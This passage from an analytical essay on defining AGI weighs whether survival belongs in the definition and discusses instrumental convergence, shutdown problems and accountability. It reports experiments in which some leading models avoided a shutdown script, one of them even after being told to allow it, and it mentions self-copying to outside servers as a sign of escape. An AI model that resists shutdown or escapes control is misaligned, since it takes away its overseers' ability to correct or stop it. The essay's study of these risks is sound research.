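His most worrying evidence is that humans have developed nuclear weapons and may be able to engineer pandemics. He uses the term "existential risk paradox" for the idea that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, because any powerful, general ability can have unforeseen consequences.

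The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because it compares one species with a group of related species. Klotz acknowledges another bias, that people see only the simple lineages that survived and not the many that died out. The mass extinctions are also a poor test because no species with general intelligence was alive during any of them. A wide geographic range was the factor that most consistently helped groups of species survive these events. Humans have spread to every continent largely because of their intelligence, so intelligence may indirectly help them survive a catastrophe.

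Humans have not existed long enough for their survival to settle much. Suppose that on one theory an intelligent species lasts a million years on average, and on another it lasts 100 million, with a constant risk of extinction each year. The chance of reaching 300,000 years is 74 per cent on the first theory and 99.7 per cent on the second, so humans' survival so far is likely on either. This supports Klotz's main conclusion, that the long-term value of general intelligence is an open question, but gives little support to his suggestion that the value may be negative.

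His argument helps the breadth position in one way, because it makes sense only if intelligence is different from the ability to survive. If they were the same, cyanobacteria would be among the most intelligent organisms on Earth and there would be no paradox. But the argument also gives supporters of breadth a reason not to assume that a very capable system will look after itself.

Supporters of viability can use the danger that large brains pose to mammals to argue that people should care whether an AI system's powers outgrow its ability to control them. But if general intelligence tends to destroy those that have it, a definition that requires both broad abilities and indefinite survival might describe something that can't exist. The analogy with AI is also loose, as Klotz admits. Large brains endanger mammals partly by slowing reproduction, whereas an operator can copy a program in minutes.

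### Does capability produce a drive to survive?

One argument for leaving survival out of the definition is that capable systems will try to survive anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", and that self-protection is one of them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if it is off, so it should try to stay on.

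The robot doesn't have to be programmed to value its own existence, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. Systems with very different goals would therefore have the same reason to stay on, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called instrumental convergence.

However, self-protection usually takes effort away from the task. Suppose an agent completes a task 90 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will. Its overall chance of success is 72 per cent. If it spends some of its effort guarding its power supply, the risk of interruption falls to 5 per cent, but its success rate when uninterrupted falls to 80 per cent. Its overall chance rises to 76 per cent, so guarding the supply is worthwhile. If the risk had been only 5 per cent to begin with, and guarding the supply cut it to 1 per cent, the agent's overall chance would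 fall from about 86 to 79 per cent, so it would do better to spend all its effort on the task.

A system's reason to stay on also lasts only as long as its goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that a chess program whose only purpose is to win has a reason to avoid being turned off during the game, but not afterward. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, considers a robot rewarded for winning as many games as possible. That robot always has another game to play, so its reason to survive never ends. The argument therefore implies a reason to survive indefinitely only for systems with open-ended goals, and it doesn't apply to systems that pursue no goals.

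A system can have a reason to survive without having the means. A chess robot bolted to a table can do little to stop someone from unplugging it. Even a system with plenty of means may use them badly. Humans, for example, built nuclear weapons even though almost all of them want their species to continue.

The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on may serve one of these goals and conflict with another, so nobody can predict what the system will do without knowing how it weighs them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the main defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power with catastrophic results.

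Some experiments have tested directly whether models protect themselves. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When told to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models avoided it 2 per cent of the time or less, but Grok 4 still avoided it 72 per cent of the time.

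Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained exactly how to comply, and also when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. The second result fits Omohundro's reasoning, because a system doesn't need to survive for its goal to be achieved if a better one will take over the work. But the models may have just been following a clearer request. Thorstad also notes that Schlatter's experiment used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no harm.

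Capability doesn't reliably produce survival, so a separate survival condition would exclude systems that are highly capable but have limited goals or no control over their surroundings. Many developers are trying to build such systems. If capability did reliably produce survival, the condition would be redundant.

### The shutdown objection

A survival condition could also reward dangerous designs. Safety researchers want AI systems that let people turn them off. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Elliott Thornley specifies that such a system should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. This system would score lower on a survival test than one that resists shutdown, because it is easier to stop.

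Thorstad discusses an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to build such systems. They train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, and measure their success with a quantity called neutrality:

$$N = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's run lasts l steps. If only two lengths are possible, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent is equally likely to bring about either. An agent that chooses the longer run 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0.

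Thorstad gives the example of an agent that moves around a grid collecting coins. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and lasts 3.5 steps on average, while an agent that always presses it lasts five. The second agent would score 43 per cent higher on a test of survival, although safety researchers were trying to build the first.

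Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps or two coins in five. A neutral agent that chooses each option half the time collects 1.5 coins on average, while an agent that always chooses the longer run collects 2. A breadth test that counted coins would therefore penalise the neutral agent too. But an evaluator can correct for this, as Cullen and colleagues do, by comparing each agent's coins with the most it could have collected in the time it had. Both agents then get full marks. A survival test can't be corrected this way, because it measures the length of the run.

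If the definition of AGI included the ability to survive, a company whose system fell just short could improve its score by making the system harder to turn off. Developers would have a reason to do this if money or prestige depended on the label.

One answer to the objection is to ignore shutdowns that people have authorised. A lamp manufacturer doesn't count it as a failure when somebody switches off the lamp. Similarly, a definition could require a system to survive power cuts and hardware faults but not a request to stop. Thorstad gives his dog as an example of how both kinds of behaviour can go together. It will eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to.

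This answers much of the objection, but someone must then decide who may authorise a shutdown. The definition would also have to address a system that persuaded its operators never to shut it down, since that system would never have a shutdown request to disobey. Thornley's second requirement rules this out, but including it would produce a definition of safe AGI rather than of AGI in general.

### Should a viable system have to be accountable?

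Fletcher and Khan accept something close to that result. They say a system with general abilities should be able to pursue long tasks while accepting interruption and correction, and operate "safely and accountably under real constraints". It should also be transparent and give people a way to seek redress. They apply these requirements to the whole arrangement of models, tools, people and institutions, and they count remaining governable as part of viability.

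They illustrate the idea with a bear in Yosemite National Park. The bear returns to the best feeding places for days, but changes its route at once when rangers put out deterrents. It survives partly by adapting to human rules. Similarly, an AI company that ignored regulators might lose its permission to operate. On this view, a system that accepts correction is more viable than one that resists it, and the shutdown objection fails.

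The argument works only while people can enforce their rules. If AI systems no longer needed humans, as in Cotra's self-sufficient population, they would lose nothing by ignoring those rules, and could be viable without being accountable. Viability therefore doesn't guarantee accountability when people would most want it to. Fletcher and Khan have to add accountability as a separate requirement, because they think it is good.

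Requiring accountability gives odd results in a definition of intelligence. A dictator is not made less intelligent by being beyond the reach of the courts. If thieves copied an AI model and ran it in secret, the copy could do everything the original could, but it would not count as AGI because nobody could hold it accountable while the thieves had it. People would also disagree about whom a system should answer to. A model that obeyed every order from a secret police force would be accountable to that force, so it could meet the requirement.

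Values enter the other positions too, since anyone who weights letters above programming is deciding what matters. But a weighting only affects how much each ability counts, whereas a requirement of accountability would make "an AGI that nobody can correct" a contradiction in terms, and many people want to warn about exactly such a system. The law requires drivers to have insurance, but it doesn't define driving as *insured* driving, so the police can still charge people with driving uninsured. Governments could likewise require accountability from anyone who operates an AGI without making it part of the definition.

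### Scoring the definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI on five criteria and separately asks who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can change it. Under this approach, the people who apply the definition must be accountable, rather than the AI system.

The five criteria concern how well a definition would settle a public dispute about whether a system is AGI. First, people should be able to test whether a system meets the definition. Second, the definition should require breadth that a claimant can't tailor to the system. Third, it should define the role of autonomy, though it may either require autonomy or exclude it. Fourth, it should specify the standard for comparison, such as a well-educated adult. Fifth, results from different years should remain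 comparable.

| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Comparable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at chosen tasks | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
| Ten-domain score | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
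| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

Aguilera Briones gives no totals because they would hide disagreements about which criterion matters most. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same marks. The low marks in the first row are a little unfair, since Aguilera Briones put that definition together from common arguments rather than taking it from a single author. The high marks for Chollet are more persuasive because they come with a specific reservation. Each new version of the ARC-AGI puzzles was harder, so scores on different versions aren't comparable.

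Viability isn't among the definitions scored, but it would score unevenly under the same rules. It would do well on autonomy, because it requires a system to maintain itself. It could also do well on the standard for comparison, since the rules allow standards unrelated to humans. It would be only partly testable, because it has no end date. It would score low on breadth, because a system that faces few dangers, like the cactus, could pass with very few abilities.

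### What each use needs

A definition that is good for settling disputes may be bad for other purposes. Aguilera Briones points out that people who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, forecasters benefit from definitions with measurable trends, and people who want an early warning should accept some false alarms. The table gives judgement-based ratings of how much five uses depend on the property that each position emphasises.

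| Use | Breadth | Learning | Power | Stability | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific comparison | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Contracts | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Law | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Forecasting | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Risk warning | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High |

Scientists need to compare systems under the same conditions. Viability is a poor basis for comparison because, like power, it depends partly on who owns a system. Scientists can still test how well different systems manage the same simulated budget, which measures their skill separately from their actual circumstances.

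The parties to a contract need to know by a certain date whether a system counts as AGI, and a buyer wants a system that will still do the work next year. Neither can wait to see whether a system lasts indefinitely. They could agree on a trial, such as a year of operation on a fixed budget without help from engineers, but it might be simpler to leave AGI out of the contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did.

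Lawmakers have to decide who must take precautions before any harm occurs. A law that covered only viable systems would exempt every model that relies on an operator for electricity, including one with access to a bank's payment system. Lawmakers would do better to consider what a system can do and what people have connected it to. Viability matters for the narrower question of whether a court order to the operator would stop the system.

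Forecasters mainly need people to agree on what would count as success. Breadth scores and economic effects both allow this if someone fixes the tasks or the measure of output in advance. Cotra's milestone also allows it, apart from the ambiguous period she expects before it.

Viability is most useful to people who want to warn about AI systems that could escape control, because a system that can keep itself running is much harder to stop. As with Cotra's milestone, they can't wait for the full property and need to watch for partial steps, such as a model that copies itself to an outside server and earns the money to rent it. An official should act on such a step even if the model scores badly in half of the ten domains.
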